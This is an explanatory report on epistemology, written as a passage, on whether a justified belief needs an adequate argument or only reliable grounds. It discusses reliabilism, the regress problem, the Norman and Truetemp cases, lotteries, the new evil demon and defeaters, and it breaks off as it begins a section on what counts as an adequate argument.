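# The privilege problem: does a justified belief need an adequate argument, or only reliable grounds?

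## What is the privilege problem?

The privilege problem is a dispute in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It concerns beliefs that people form in ways that usually lead to the truth but can't support with a good argument. Some philosophers hold that such beliefs can be justified. Others hold that a justified believer must also have reasons that support the belief from her own point of view. The dispute affects even ordinary beliefs, since hardly anyone could argue that their eyesight is trustworthy without relying on it.

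Ines and Paul are in the same room, and both correctly believe that it is 21 degrees. Ines has read the thermometer on the wall, which she compared last week with two others and found accurate. Paul has a hunch. He has never checked his hunches about temperature against an instrument and has no idea where they come from, but they are exactly as accurate as the thermometer. The obvious difference is that Ines could explain why her number is likely to be correct and Paul could not. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters for justification.

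Paul's case resembles Mr. Truetemp's but is simpler. The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented Truetemp to challenge theories that tie justification to reliability. In the passage reproduced in the blog post *Mr. True-Temp* (2006), a surgeon implants a device in Truetemp that accurately measures the temperature and keeps giving him correct thoughts about it. He doesn't notice its pinhead-sized sensor on his scalp.

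### The terms

A *ground* is what a person's belief rests on, such as an experience, another belief or an instrument reading. Ines's grounds are the reading and what she knows about the thermometer. Paul's only ground is his feeling that it is 21 degrees. *Basing* is the relation between a belief and the grounds on which the person actually holds it. If Ines also heard a weather report this morning, but it plays no part in why she holds her belief, she has not based her belief on it.

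Someone has *propositional justification* for a claim when she has good enough grounds to believe it, whether or not she believes it on those grounds. Her belief has *doxastic justification* when she holds it in a justified way. Suppose Ines reads the thermometer but believes that it is 21 degrees only because 21 is her lucky number. She has propositional justification, but her belief lacks doxastic justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, but that this is not sufficient. Some disagree, for instance in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, and theories differ over what basing consists in.

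An *argument* is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. It is *adequate* when the believer is justified in accepting the premises and they support the conclusion well enough to justify believing it. Ines's argument is that the thermometer reads 21 and is accurate, so the temperature is 21 degrees. She need not have gone through it in her head. BonJour (1978) holds in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that it is enough if the inference is available to her when someone questions the belief, and if its availability is in the end her reason for holding the belief. His example is the belief that the sheet of paper in front of him is the one he was typing on the day before.

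*Inferential justification* comes from other justified beliefs. For example, Ines's beliefs about the thermometer justify her belief about the temperature. *Non-inferential justification* does not come from other justified beliefs. Ines's belief that she feels tired probably has this kind of justification.

*Reliabilism* makes a belief's justification depend on whether the believer formed it in a way that tends to yield true beliefs. In the simplest version that Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, sets out, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it, and a process is usually taken to be reliable when it yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs across some relevant range of situations. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, left the required ratio vague. It lies below 100 per cent, so a reliably formed belief can be false. Paul's belief seems to pass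 this test. (Goldman also listed hunches among the processes that tend to produce error, so a good deal hangs on whether one describes Paul's process as "hunching" or as "Paul's hunching about temperature".)

*Internalism* holds that justification depends only on what lies within the believer's mind or is accessible to reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the standard illustration, a brain in a vat that has exactly the experiences of an ordinary person. An internalist will say that a brain with Ines's experiences is as justified as Ines, even though there is no thermometer near it. Paul, however, differs from Ines internally, because he cannot recall any check of his hunches.

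A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a justification the believer would otherwise have. If Ines learns that the thermometer has been standing in direct sun all morning, her reading no longer justifies her belief about the room. Paul has no defeater of this kind, because nothing he knows counts for or against his hunches in particular.

A justified belief is not always knowledge. Suppose the thermometer jammed at 21 overnight and the room happens to be at 21 degrees now. Ines is justified, but she is right only by luck, and most philosophers would deny that she knows the temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* makes the same point with a stopped clock that shows three at three o'clock. A justified belief can also be false, such as a woman's belief about her birthday when her birth certificate, medical records and family all give the same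 wrong date.

Justification is also not simply freedom from blame. Paul cannot help his hunches, and nobody would blame him for them. Some philosophers define a justified belief as one that the believer has no obligation to avoid. Critics point to people in isolated and badly misinformed societies, who breach no obligation but whose beliefs still seem poorly justified. Defenders have replies, but for Paul's case it is enough that he could be blameless whether or not his belief is justified.

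### Three claims that cannot all be true

The contrast between Ines and Paul suggests that a justified belief needs an argument. That idea conflicts with two others that are just as natural.

1. Every justified belief needs an adequate argument.
2. An argument justifies its conclusion only if the thinker is justified in accepting its premises and the step from the premises to the conclusion.
3. Finite thinkers have justified beliefs.

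The demand for an argument reflects how people challenge each other's beliefs. If someone is asked why they believe something and can offer only a guess or a horoscope, their belief does not seem justified, even if it is true.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Ali Hasan and Richard Fumerton illustrate the condition on premises and steps with examples. In one, a man concludes that Fred will die soon because he believes Fred has cancer, but his belief about the cancer is only a hunch. His conclusion is then no better justified than the hunch. In another, a man infers Fred's early death from a short line on Fred's palm. He is right about the line but has no reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. His case is similar to Paul's, because Hasan and Fumerton say he would remain unjustified even if palm lines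 did correlate with lifespan, as long as he had no reason to think so.

Denying that finite thinkers have justified beliefs means accepting a scepticism so radical that nobody could be justified in believing it. BonJour thinks there is a strong, though not absolute, presumption against this outcome.

These claims imply that if Ines is justified in believing that it is 21 degrees, she has an adequate argument and is justified in accepting that the thermometer is accurate. That belief needs an argument too, presumably from last week's comparison with two other thermometers. She must then be justified in thinking that those were accurate, that she remembers the comparison correctly, and that agreement among three instruments is a sign of accuracy. Each of these beliefs needs its own argument. Hasan and Fumerton observe that the regresses multiply because the condition covers steps as well as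 premises, and that she would have to complete infinitely many infinitely long chains of reasoning to be justified in believing anything.

BonJour distinguishes four ways such a chain might turn out. It might stop at unjustified beliefs, which would leave every belief that depends on them arbitrary. It might continue forever through new premises, or it might circle back to premises already used. Or it might stop at beliefs whose justification doesn't depend on inference from other beliefs. Philosophers who think the chain ends in this last way are *foundationalists*.

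Strictly, the three claims entail only that justified beliefs rest on chains that never stop. They become inconsistent once one adds that no endless chain, whether infinite or circular, can justify anything for a finite thinker. Andrew Cling built this addition into a version of the problem that he published in 2008. Roche, in *A reply to Cling's "The epistemic regress problem"*, quotes its three theses: only supported propositions provide support; propositions supported only by endless chains are unsupported; and at least one proposition is supported by a proposition. Let *Sxy* mean that *x* is supported by *y*. The thesis that only supported propositions provide support is then

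∀x∀y (Sxy → ∃z Syz),

which means that whatever supports something has some support of its own. Anything supported therefore stands at the head of a chain without end. Cling's thesis about endless chains amounts to saying that if support requires such a chain, nothing is supported, and this contradicts the thesis that something is. Cling's three theses concern support and are silent about justification, which leaves room for someone to hold that a belief can be justified without any support from other propositions.

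Coherentists and infinitists dispute the added assumption. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system, so a circle of mutual support need not be vicious. On the theory that Roche defends against Cling, one belief is a reason for another because the believer's whole system is in fact coherent, whether or not she believes that it is. This blocks a new regress about coherence, but it also brings the coherentist nearer to the reliabilist than one might expect. Ines's reasons would count as reasons because of a fact about her beliefs that she may never have considered, much as Paul's hunch, for the reliabilist, is justified because of an accuracy he has never checked.

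Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept that the chain of reasons has no end. Critics object that a finite mind cannot go through an infinite series. Infinitists answer that the reasons need only be available to the thinker, who produces as many as the occasion demands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* presents a harder objection. For any proposition P, one can start from "Q, and if Q then P", support that with "R, and if R then all of that", and continue without end. One can build an endless chain for not-P in the same way. So having an endless chain is not enough to justify a belief, and whatever distinguishes the good chain might justify the belief even without an endless chain. Klein replies that proper conditions on availability will exclude one of the two chains. Nobody seems to have produced a suitable infinite chain for an everyday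 belief like Ines's, so the infinitist's solution is still hard to assess.

One can also weaken the condition on arguments. In *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, Michael Huemer rejects the requirement that the thinker be justified in accepting the inferential step, and requires only that the evidence actually make the conclusion probable. Murphy (2015), in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, offers a counterexample to the rule that the premises must be justified. But Hasan and Fumerton point out that either requirement alone generates a regress. Avoiding the regress this way would mean giving up both, and it would then be hard to say what is wrong with inferring Fred's death from a hunch about cancer.

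### Privileged grounds

Foundationalists deny that every justified belief needs an argument. If they are right, some grounds can justify a belief even when the believer has no argument from the ground to the belief. These are called *privileged grounds*, and holding a belief on such a ground is called *privileged basing*. The privilege problem is to say which grounds, if any, are privileged and why.

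This report uses the terms "privilege problem" and "privileged basing", which are not established labels. Foundationalists more often speak of direct, immediate or intuitive justification, terms collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. The nearest published label is "privilege foundationalism", which the encyclopedia's 2005 entry on epistemology uses for the view that basic beliefs owe their justification to a special status, such as being impossible to get wrong or impossible to doubt. In this report, by contrast, a privileged ground may be fallible.

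Two other uses of the word concern different questions. *Privileged access* is the special way in which people are supposed to know their own thoughts and sensations, as when someone knows without investigation that she has a headache. A ground can be privileged without concerning the believer's own mind. Writers on social knowledge also speak of the *epistemic privilege* of a standpoint, meaning that people in a certain social position, often a disadvantaged one, are better placed than others to understand some part of social life. This privilege concerns who is well placed to know, and people who have it may also have excellent arguments.

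If some grounds justify a belief without an argument, something must distinguish them from lucky hunches. Requiring immunity to error would do so, but it would rule out nearly everything people ordinarily take themselves to see. Under that requirement, I might be justified in believing that a hat looks blue to me, but not that it is blue. Many foundationalists therefore hold that the experience of seeing a blue hat can justify the belief that the hat is blue. They then have to explain why experiences can justify beliefs, and their explanations have different implications for Paul's hunch. If an experience justifies a belief only when the person remembers that experiences of that kind have been accurate, Paul's hunch fails, because he has never checked one. If it does so because it presents its content as true in the way that seeing does, the hunch probably fails again, since a number merely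 occurred to him and he didn't feel that the room was at 21 degrees. If it does so because experiences of its type reliably produce true beliefs, the hunch seems to qualify.

Infinitists ask why we should think that beliefs with any such marker are likely to be true. If the believer must be able to answer, she needs an argument, and her ground was never privileged. If she need not be able to answer, she is in roughly the same position with respect to the marker as Paul is with respect to the accuracy of his hunches. Reliabilists accept this consequence, and their opponents take it as a reason to reject reliabilism.

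## Is it enough that a belief is reliably formed?

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) is the classic statement of the view that might vindicate Paul. Philosophers had often assumed that someone with a justified belief can state her justification, and so studied justification by asking what she would say in the belief's defence. Goldman did not assume that she can state a justification, or even that she has anything one could call a justification. Something has to make her belief justified, but it may simply be a fact about how she came to hold it.

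### Goldman's theory

Goldman wanted to say when a belief is justified without using "justified", "evidence", "reason" or any other term of epistemic appraisal, much as a utilitarian says which actions are right by talking only about happiness. He first tried conditions that ignore a belief's causes and found counterexamples to each. One such condition counts a belief as justified whenever holding it guarantees that it is true. In the counterexample, a fraudulent logic teacher, whom Humperdink has no reason to trust, tells him that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true, so he believes a forty-part statement. One of its parts is "I exist", and although he understands the whole statement, he doesn't notice that it follows from that part. Nobody could believe the statement falsely, since anyone who believes something exists. Humperdink's belief is still unjustified,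 according to Goldman because he arrived at it in a bad way.

The theory therefore looks at causes. A belief-forming process, in Goldman's sense, is a type of operation inside the believer, such as seeing or remembering, that takes in certain states and gives out beliefs. It has to be a type because only types have success rates. (How broadly to describe the type is a well-known difficulty for reliabilists, the generality problem.)

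Some processes are *belief-independent*, meaning they take no beliefs as inputs. Vision is the usual example. A belief that comes directly from a reliable process of this kind is justified.

Inference and memory are *belief-dependent*, because they start from beliefs the person already has. Goldman judges them by *conditional reliability*, the proportion of their outputs that are true when their inputs are true. It would be unfair to count the outputs that come from false inputs, since even perfect reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises.

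Suppose that Ines converts Celsius readings to Fahrenheit in her head. She does this a hundred times, and eighty of the readings she starts from are correct. She converts seventy-six of those eighty correctly. The other twenty conversions start from a wrong reading and end in a wrong answer. Only 76 per cent of her answers are true, but the conditional reliability of her arithmetic is

P(output true | input true) = 76/80 = 0.95.

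With a bad thermometer that is right only twenty times in a hundred, and arithmetic as good as before, she gets nineteen true answers in a hundred. Her success rate falls to 19 per cent, but her conditional reliability is still 19/20, or 0.95.

Correct arithmetic on bad readings can still give a wrong answer, so Goldman adds that the result of a conditionally reliable process is justified only if the beliefs it started from were justified. We apply the two rules backwards through a belief's history, and the belief is justified if every branch begins with a reliable belief-independent process and continues through conditionally reliable ones. (If a belief has two separate sources, each enough to sustain it, only one needs such a history.) Goldman accepted that this is a kind of foundationalism. The regress stops at processes like vision, which take no beliefs as input and require no argument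 from the believer. On this account, a ground is privileged because the process leading from it to the belief is reliable.

The theory also makes justification depend on the past. Someone who learned a date from compelling evidence may have forgotten the evidence and might be unable to defend her belief, but Goldman holds that memory has preserved her justification.

In a note, Goldman raised a problem about long chains of inference. Suppose vision is right nine times in ten, and each later inference preserves a truth nine times in ten and never turns an error back into a truth. After one look and six inferences, the probability that the conclusion is true is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If nine in ten is reliable enough, the conclusion counts as justified although it is more likely false than true. Goldman replied that people formed the ordinary concept of justification without noticing such chains,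 and that one could strengthen the theory to exclude them. The view that a justified belief needs an adequate argument has the same problem if each step of an argument need only make the next one probable.

Finally, Goldman needed to deal with defeaters. Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that time are inventions. Jones has excellent reason to trust them, but he goes on believing the memories, which are genuine. His beliefs come from a reliable process and yet don't look justified. Goldman therefore required that the believer have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it as well. Jones fails this requirement because he could have taken his parents' word into account, which would have led him to stop believing. Goldman rejected the alternative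 of requiring Jones to have a reliably formed belief that his memory is reliable, partly because it would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children, who have no views about where their beliefs come from.

This no-defeater clause gives the believer's own perspective a purely negative role. Her other information can remove her justification, but she doesn't need any of it to be justified in the first place.

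### Reasons to accept it

Goldman's main evidence was a pattern in familiar cases. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning produce justified beliefs that are mostly true, whereas wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning produce unjustified beliefs that are often false. The pattern extends to degrees of justification. A walker who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he glimpsed something far away, and distant glimpses mislead people more often.

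Beddor points out that evidentialists can explain the same pattern. They hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it, and a good look at a goat provides better evidence than a glimpse. So familiar cases don't settle whether reliability or evidence makes a belief justified. But these cases are hard to reconcile with the demand for an argument, unless one is generous about which arguments the walker has.

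Reliabilists can also explain why anyone who cares about truth should care about justification. If justified beliefs are reliably formed, they will tend to be true. Evidentialists can say something similar, because a belief that the evidence supports is likely to be true given that evidence. But if the evidence consists only of a person's experiences, as many internalists think, most of her beliefs could be false even if her evidence supports them all. Reliabilists doubt that this connection to truth is strong enough to make justification worth caring about.

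The most direct evidence against requiring an argument comes from children and animals. A two-year-old sees that the dog is in the garden. She has no concept of reliability and could not argue from her visual experience to the conclusion that the dog is there, but few people would call her belief unjustified. An internalist may answer that her experience justifies it. That is a fair reply to reliabilism, but an internalist who gives it is treating her experience as a privileged ground, and so accepts that she needs no argument.

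Reliabilism can also be used against sceptics, who claim that nobody can be justified in believing that she is sitting in a chair unless she can rule out that a demon is deceiving her. Reliabilists hold that she is justified if her senses are in fact reliable, whether or not she can rule out the demon. Beddor describes this as a proof that justification is possible. It is not meant to persuade a sceptic that anybody's senses are reliable.

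### Experts who cannot say how they know

Some adults are like the two-year-old, but only in one narrow field. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex with great accuracy and, in the philosophers' version, doesn't know what cues she uses. The philosopher Robert Brandom thought that such experts show what is right about reliabilism. If the chicken-sexer correctly believes that a chick is male, and her belief comes from a reliable ability, others can credit her with knowledge even though she can offer no reasons.

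Brandom also thought that reliabilists had concluded too much from such people. A chicken-sexer who knows her own success rate does have a reason for her belief, which is that she is usually right about chicks. Brandom allowed that an expert who is reliable without realising it may have knowledge too, but only as an exception among people who can usually give reasons for what they believe. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things responds reliably, but it doesn't believe that anything is red, because it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red or what would count against it. On Brandom's view, having beliefs means being able to use them as premises and to support them with other beliefs. People in a community where nobody ever gave reasons would therefore have no beliefs, and so could not have even unreflective knowledge.

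He added that anyone who trusts the chicken-sexer makes their own inference, from "she believes the chick is male" to "the chick is male". He thought reliability matters to us because it makes that inference a good one.

Even if Brandom is right about what it takes to have beliefs, it doesn't follow that every justified belief needs a reason. A person may have to be able to reason about chicks to believe anything about them, and still be justified in a particular belief about a chick without having an argument for it. Such exceptions may also be more common than the chicken-sexer case suggests. They include Goldman's person who has forgotten her evidence, and a survivor of violence who can no longer recall the details but whose conviction about what happened is true and not accidental. Brandom's argument is least persuasive to those who think that dogs and infants have beliefs, since it implies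 that they have none in the full sense.

### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour devised a series of clairvoyants to show that reliability is not enough for justification. Hauptli (2013) describes them in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha, Casper and Maud all have reliable clairvoyant powers, and all correctly believe that the President is in New York. But Samantha ignores evidence that he is elsewhere, Casper has tested his power many times and never confirmed it, and Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that clairvoyance doesn't exist. A reliabilist can say that all three have defeaters.

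BonJour's case of Norman is harder to dismiss. BonJour stipulates that Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable, and that Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or that he has it. Through clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is, and no image or sensation accompanies the belief.

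BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does believe it, he has no reason to, so he can't use it to justify his belief about the President. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should dismiss the thought as a hunch. Suppose that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour argues that if Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails. An onlooker who knew Norman's record could treat his belief as evidence of where the President is, but Norman himself is in no position to do so.

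Lehrer's Truetemp case, which Nagel (2012) quotes in full in *Knowledge and Reliability*, differs from the Norman case in some details. A device in Truetemp's head gives him thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about it so obsessively, but he never checks a thermometer. He accepts the thoughts unreflectively, and Lehrer stipulates that the device causes this too. When Truetemp accepts that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know it. Lehrer's verdict is about knowledge, while BonJour's also covers justification. Beddor suggests that the case is persuasive partly because Truetemp's belief is so precise, since ordinary people can't tell the temperature to the degree and Truetemp has no reason to think he is unusual.

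BonJour's argument relies on a duty to "reflect critically upon one's beliefs", which may be too demanding. Hauptli cites an example from the philosopher Robert Fogelin, in which people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. They sense this through receptors in their muscles and joints that most of them have never heard of, and some of them believe that there are only five senses, which rules this one out. Nobody thinks them irresponsible for trusting it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, likewise argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. BonJour could answer that people have had a lifetime of finding their limbs where they expected them, whereas Norman has checked nothing. That difference is real, but a toddler probably does not need such a history to be justified in believing that her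 arm is raised.

Reliabilists who share BonJour's verdict need to explain it. In 1986 Goldman suggested that Norman does have a defeater, because he ought to conclude that he probably lacks such a power. If he had it, he would have noticed signs of it, such as inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true, and he has noticed none. Beddor finds this attractive and extends it to Truetemp, who knows how unlikely it is that he has a thermometer in his head. It would also apply to Paul, who knows nothing that bears on his own hunches in particular but presumably knows that people in general cannot sense the temperature to the degree.

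The obvious objection is that BonJour said Norman had no evidence either way. Goldman answered that it is hard to imagine such an adult, so Beddor imagines a baby. Baby Norman lies in his crib and believes by sight that his mother is standing over him, by hearing that the dog is barking, and by reliable clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He hasn't lived long enough to learn anything from the absence of confirmation. Beddor thinks the baby's clairvoyant belief is justified, or at least much better off than the adult Norman's. He concedes that some people find it less justified than the baby's belief about his mother. I put only moderate weight on the case, because we rarely accuse babies of irresponsibility about anything, and that might explain our leniency just as well as the lack of a defeater does.

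Jack Lyons proposes that reliability is enough only for beliefs that come from a *primal system*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives his two conditions for such a system: its outputs don't result from reasoning that the person can introspect, and it develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight qualifies, but a surgical implant does not. Neither does Norman's clairvoyance if it came from something like a recent encounter with radioactive waste, as Lyons takes the story to suggest. In support, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, an alien whose species has evolved clairvoyance as a normal sense. Nyrmoon has never reflected on whether his clairvoyance is reliable, but the belief it gives him about his own president still seems justified.

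Beddor replies with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the sense but gained an even better version of it from radioactive waste an hour later. On Lyons's view her beliefs are unjustified, but Beddor doubts that an accident so early in life could matter so much. He also notes, following Ghijsen, that readers naturally assume that Nyrmoon has used his power before and knows others who have it. If we stipulate that he has no such background, his case looks a lot like Norman's. Graham (2014), in *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, makes the opposite criticism, that Lyons gives the origins of a belief too small a role.

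John Greco requires that a reliable disposition be stable and well integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. Perhaps Norman's clairvoyance isn't integrated, because it produces few beliefs, which have little to do with his others. But if he had clairvoyant beliefs every day, and they all fit with what he sees and hears, they still wouldn't obviously be justified. Greco also suggests that an integrated disposition responds to counterevidence. Norman fails that test only if he has counterevidence, so the proposal depends on the claim that he has a defeater.

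Reliabilists can also try to explain the intuition away. Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, sorted by what they take to be reliable, and compare each new case with the lists. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so people judge against Norman even after hearing that he is reliable. Truetemp's device is on neither list. Nagel objects that not matching anything on the good list might explain why people hesitate about Truetemp, but not why they firmly judge against him.

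Nagel's own explanation is that Truetemp isn't reliable. The device puts accurate thoughts into his head, but he has to accept them before he believes them. People normally stop to consider where a strange thought came from, and this checking is reliable only if they have something relevant to consider. Truetemp has nothing relevant to consider and accepts the thought anyway, which is a bad way to form beliefs. But Lehrer stipulates that the device causes the acceptance too. If it makes him accept only its own accurate thoughts, the two stages together will produce only true beliefs about the temperature. Nagel can still say that unreflective acceptance in general is unreliable, but then the dispute is about how broadly to describe the process.

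*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several reliabilist replies and then looks for the answer in higher-order defeat, which concerns how a person formed her belief rather than whether it is true. This also seems to me the most promising approach, because it can count Norman's belief as unjustified while still counting the two-year-old's as justified. But it requires a satisfactory account of defeat.

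### Lotteries

A different objection to sufficiency concerns how often a process gets things right. Suppose Jim has told a friend he will be in Tallahassee next Monday, and her evidence makes this 99.9 per cent probable. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999 per cent probability of losing. The friend's belief is a thousand times as likely to be wrong as the belief that a particular ticket will lose. Yet if Jim turns up, it is natural to say that she knew he would, while nobody knows before the draw that a particular ticket will lose.

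Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses this contrast to argue against the idea that a high proportion of true beliefs is what matters. He adds a case in which two people judge the same widgets from a factory where exactly one in every thousand is defective. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without looking at his detector, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully and errs three times in 1,000. Adler holds that Jones, but not Smith, can know that a widget is OK, although Smith is more reliable.

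A reliabilist who treats passing and rejecting widgets as separate processes can still say that Jones knows because she is more reliable. Assume that Jones is equally likely to err on good and on defective widgets. In a million widgets, 1,000 are defective, and she catches 997 of them. She also wrongly rejects 2,997 of the 999,000 good ones, so only about a quarter of her rejections are correct, which is why Smith can offer to bet against her whenever they disagree. But of the 996,006 widgets she passes, only three are defective. When she judges a widget OK, she is right 99.9997 per cent of the time, against Smith's 99.9. Adler derives the same 99.9997 per cent figure for a third worker, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known defect rate.

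That kind of reply doesn't work for lottery tickets, because in a large enough lottery the belief that a ticket will lose meets any standard of reliability short of perfection. Adler's explanation is that being fallible differs from having a built-in rate of failure. Smith's method guarantees one mistake in every thousand widgets. Jones might get every widget right, and any mistake she makes happens because something interfered with a method that would otherwise have worked. Similarly, the friend's evidence about Jim already supports the assumption that conditions will be normal, whereas a lottery ticket has a chance of winning even under normal conditions.

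Some philosophers will say that the ticket holder is justified in believing she will lose but does not know it. They then have to accept that she could be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, even though she knows that one will win. Either way, she has an excellent argument for her belief, so if the belief falls short, it is not for lack of an argument.

### The new evil demon

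The most famous challenge to the claim that reliability is *necessary* is Stewart Cohen's new evil demon problem. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary, but a demon causes all her experiences. When she seems to pick up her coffee, there is no cup. Perception is unreliable in her world, so the simple theory implies that none of her perceptual beliefs is justified. Most people think they are justified, because her experiences are exactly like those of someone with real coffee.

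Some reliabilists insist that Renée is unjustified but blameless, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because his speedometer has just failed. But it would be odd for her to deny that she is drinking coffee, or to suspend judgement, so she seems to be believing as she should and not just to have an excuse. Lyons points out that her inferences can still be conditionally reliable. If Renée infers from her beliefs about the coffee and the birdsong that both are real, her inference is good even though its premises are false. However, this does not justify the perceptual beliefs themselves, and it is little credit to Renée, since someone with absurd beliefs can also make good inferences. In Beddor's example, Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese, along with several other absurdities, and correctly infers their conjunction.

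Others still hold that Renée is justified, but measure reliability in a different world from hers. If justification depends on how well perception works in the world of the person making the judgement, we can truly call Renée justified, because perception works in our world. But the demon, speaking in its own world, could then truly say that *our* perceptual beliefs are unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant by Juan Comesaña, on which "Renée is justified" is true on one reading and false on another, depending on which world's reliability is meant.

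In 1986 Goldman tried measuring reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about what sorts of things exist and happen. Critics asked why those beliefs should determine what is justified if they are themselves unjustified. A more recent proposal defines normal conditions as those in which a process can fulfil its function. Eyesight has the function of representing the surroundings accurately because creatures have eyesight as a result of its doing so. The demon stops Renée's eyesight from fulfilling this function, so her conditions are not normal, and her beliefs can still count as justified if she or her ancestors once lived in a world like ours. But if her family has always lived under the demon, their eyesight never represented anything accurately and so never acquired that function. The reliabilist must then say that she is unjustified.

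I think the functional account is the best of these replies, but it makes Renée's justification depend on her ancestry, which is hard to believe. Goldman had considered a reversed case in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. He wasn't sure whether wishful thinkers in that world would be justified, and he suggested that one might ignore worlds that someone is manipulating. That would deal with both demons, but the restriction has little to do with reliability as such.

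### Defeat

Reliabilists have used defeaters to reply to the cases of Jones, Norman and Truetemp, so those replies depend on whether they can explain defeat. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery and believes that it is red. Steph, a member of staff, tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lamps. Steph is mistaken, but Dina should now doubt that the sculpture is red. If she goes on believing it, her belief still comes from good eyesight in good light.

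Goldman's clause treats Dina's belief as defeated because believing Steph is a reliable process that was available to her and would have led her to stop believing that the sculpture is red. One could instead say that Dina's process has changed from seeing to *seeing while ignoring a warning*. But most people would still call it seeing, and a reliabilist would have to show that every such process is unreliable, which Goldman's clause doesn't require.

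BonJour objected to the clause with the example of Cecil, a historian who answers a question correctly by sound historical methods. Cecil also has a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly, though he has no reason to trust it, and this time it would have given the wrong answer. Consulting it would have changed his mind, so the clause seems to count his belief as defeated, which is absurd. But Goldman had already said that he meant only processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, and looking into a crystal ball is gathering new evidence.

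Beddor gives an example that this restriction doesn't exclude. Harry sees a tree and believes that there is one. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic, and he admires Unger enough to follow that advice. If Harry thought about Unger now, he would correctly predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would do so. The prediction is reliable and uses only information Harry already has. Goldman's clause therefore implies that Harry's belief is defeated, but surely it is still justified, since he is looking at the tree in good light.

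The clause also fails when something defeats the defeater. Suppose that just after Steph has spoken, the curator tells Dina that Steph is thinking of a different exhibition. Dina can now go back to believing that the sculpture is red. But believing Steph is still a reliable process, and if Dina had used it, she would have given up her belief. Under the clause, one such process is enough to defeat a belief, however many others would restore it.

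The natural repair is to count only the processes the believer could *and should* have used. Harry has no reason to ask himself what Unger would say, and Dina should not take Steph's word once the curator has corrected it. But this "should" is epistemic, and Goldman had set out to explain justification without epistemic terms. Beddor thinks a theory combining reliability with evidence may do better.

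### What remains of the demand for an argument

If Norman is unjustified, reliability alone is not enough, but it doesn't follow that he needs an argument. Besides an argument, he lacks any experience of seeing the President, any sign that people can have such powers, and a faculty that developed the way eyes do. Some of these would improve his position without giving him an argument. An experience as vivid as sight, for example, might make his belief seem as natural as the walker's belief about the goat. BonJour would ask why Norman should trust the experience, but he would then also have to ask why the walker and the two-year-old should trust theirs.

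The verdict on Renée is the strongest evidence against reliabilism, but it doesn't support the view that justified beliefs need arguments. Her belief about the coffee seems justified because of her experience, and like other people, she doesn't argue from that experience to her belief. A person can therefore reject Goldman's theory because of Renée and still agree with him that some beliefs need no argument.

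Goldman's theory shows that one can stop the regress in a principled way without counting every guess as a justified belief. But it has not shown that a believer's reasons are irrelevant, because its defenders cannot yet explain defeat without referring to what she has reason to think. Defeat matters in Paul's case because he is an adult who knows that people generally can't sense the temperature to the degree. A reliabilist can therefore agree with BonJour that Paul should distrust his hunches. They still disagree about a small child with the same gift, who is always right about the temperature and has never heard that other people can't do this.

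## What would an adequate argument be?

Unlike the child who is always right about the temperature, Ines has an argument for her belief, though she probably couldn't list everything her reasoning takes for granted. To explain the difference between them, we need an account of what it takes to have an argument.

Most epistemologists start from the same partial answer, which Malmgren (2020), in *Goodness, availability, and argument structure*, calls the *standard conception* of inferential justification. To be inferentially justified in believing a conclusion, a person needs a good argument for it. Her belief in each non-redundant premise (each premise the argument needs) must also be antecedently justified, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on the conclusion. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a person could meet them and still be unjustified because she has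 a defeater.

### Sven's umbrella

In Malmgren's example, Sven comes in soaking wet and angry. Aya sees this and comes to believe that someone stole his umbrella. She can't see a theft, so if her belief is justified, she seems to have inferred it.

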